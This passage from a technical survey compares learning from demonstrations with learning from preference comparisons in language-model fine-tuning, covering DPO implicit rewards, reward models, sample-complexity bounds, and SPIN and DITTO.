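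If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. They tested this in two ways. First, they used summaries of only two words, which require hardly any planning, and the extra round improved the win rate by about 1% at most. Second, they used overlap with a human-written summary of each post as the reward. To judge that well, a model would have to know the human summaries, and then it could simply write them. The extra round brought no improvement in this test. They also predict that the advantage would vanish with unlimited comparisons, since the data would then show the right next word in every situation, but their dataset was evidently far smaller than that.

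The experiment suggests that someone with few labels should consider training a reward model and generating new answers, as Ziegler and colleagues did, at least when the judge's task is simple, such as recognising a cheerful sentence. It doesn't show that comparisons work better than demonstrations, because it tests two ways of using comparisons.

The explanation is disputed. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO-style model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce correct ones. They gave a 1B Pythia model descriptions of networks of points and asked for a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. After training on pairs of right and wrong routes, the model's implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly,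 slightly more than an ordinary reward model's 98.0%, but the model produced no correct routes.

A developer who checks a DPO model by how well it ranks pairs could see an almost perfect score and still get useless answers. To score every correct answer one point above every wrong one with a beta of 0.1, the model needs to make correct answers at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable. If a correct answer's probability was one in a trillion before training, it is still only about one in 45 million afterward.

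Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's dependence on particular words. Raising the reward of one answer may not raise the reward of a paraphrase, and can lower it. In tests with six models, ordinary reward models usually did better when the answers were paraphrases or translations, while DPO's implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code. This result undermines the idea that DPO ranks answers badly because it also has to learn to write them. The benefit of new summaries still stands, and may come partly from a reward model that responds more to meaning than to wording. With only a few hundred pairs, a developer using DPO has good reason to vary the wording of the chosen answers.

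Larger models may benefit more from the gap between how well they judge answers and how well they write them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models on their own comparisons of answers. The trained model's win rate against the original rose steadily with size, from 54.6% at 0.6B parameters to 75.2% at 14B. No person has to label these comparisons, so human labels could go to the cases where the model's judgement differs from the user's.

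### Demonstrations and comparisons in theory

A demonstration contains many bits, but not all of them help to identify what its writer wants. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) considers a learner that knows the right reward is one of N candidates. If the demonstrations are ideal, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to log N, so in the worst case even a long demonstration reveals only a roughly fixed amount about the reward. Comparisons can't improve on logarithmic growth, since telling N candidates apart takes at least log₂ N bits.

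The number of demonstrations needed drops to log N / log k if the learner may return k answers and only one has to be good. Returning 16 answers instead of two cuts that number to about a quarter. The paper proves that a similar saving is possible even when the demonstrations are poor. A writing tool can use this result by offering several drafts, and the user's choice among them provides new preference data.

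Demonstrations are less efficient when their writers differ. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a proof by Setlur and colleagues that the shortfall in reward of a model imitating a varied group of experts shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. With a learned verifier, which scores possible answers, the shortfall can shrink as fast as 1/n. A hundred times as much data would reduce it by a factor of 100 instead of at most ten. This could matter to a company whose staff all answer customers well but in different styles. However, a verifier differs from a set of preference labels, and noisy labels could remove the faster rate.

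The analysis by Misra and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because it uses the same user edits for both methods. Write M for the number of candidate models that training chooses from and ε for the error the developer will accept. The following amounts of data are sufficient, up to constants:

SFT: n ≈ log M / ε², plus an error that remains if users edit only partially

DPO: n ≈ C × log M / (β² s² ε²)

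Here C measures how badly the edits cover the answers that the candidate models might give, and s is the slope of the logistic function at the largest margin those models allow. Raising that margin from zero to 3 lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.045, which makes the bound about 30 times as large. Both C and the margin tend to be small when all the candidates stay close to the reference model, so DPO should need much less data for a slight change of tone than for a completely new way of answering. These amounts of data are sufficient but not always necessary, so the formulas can't show which method needs fewer examples in a particular case.

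Adding the model's own answers as rejected ones doesn't necessarily teach it more than the demonstrations alone would. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified version of SPIN, which pairs each demonstration with an answer from the current model, makes the same updates as SFT on average. Because the model samples these answers from its own distribution, the updates that make them less likely average to zero. DITTO uses similar pairs and did better than SFT, so its advantage must come from features that the simplified version lacks. Likely candidates are DPO's weighting of the pairs and the frozen reference model.

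Demonstrations can also reduce the number of comparisons a system needs later. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a system that first imitates an expert and then asks people to compare its attempts. The paper bounds the system's regret, the total reward it loses while learning from comparisons. This bound falls towards zero as the number of demonstrations grows, because imitation has already ruled out most of the bad options. That supports running SFT before preference tuning, but the proof assumes expert demonstrations, so it doesn't cover a developer whose only examples are worse than her model's own output.
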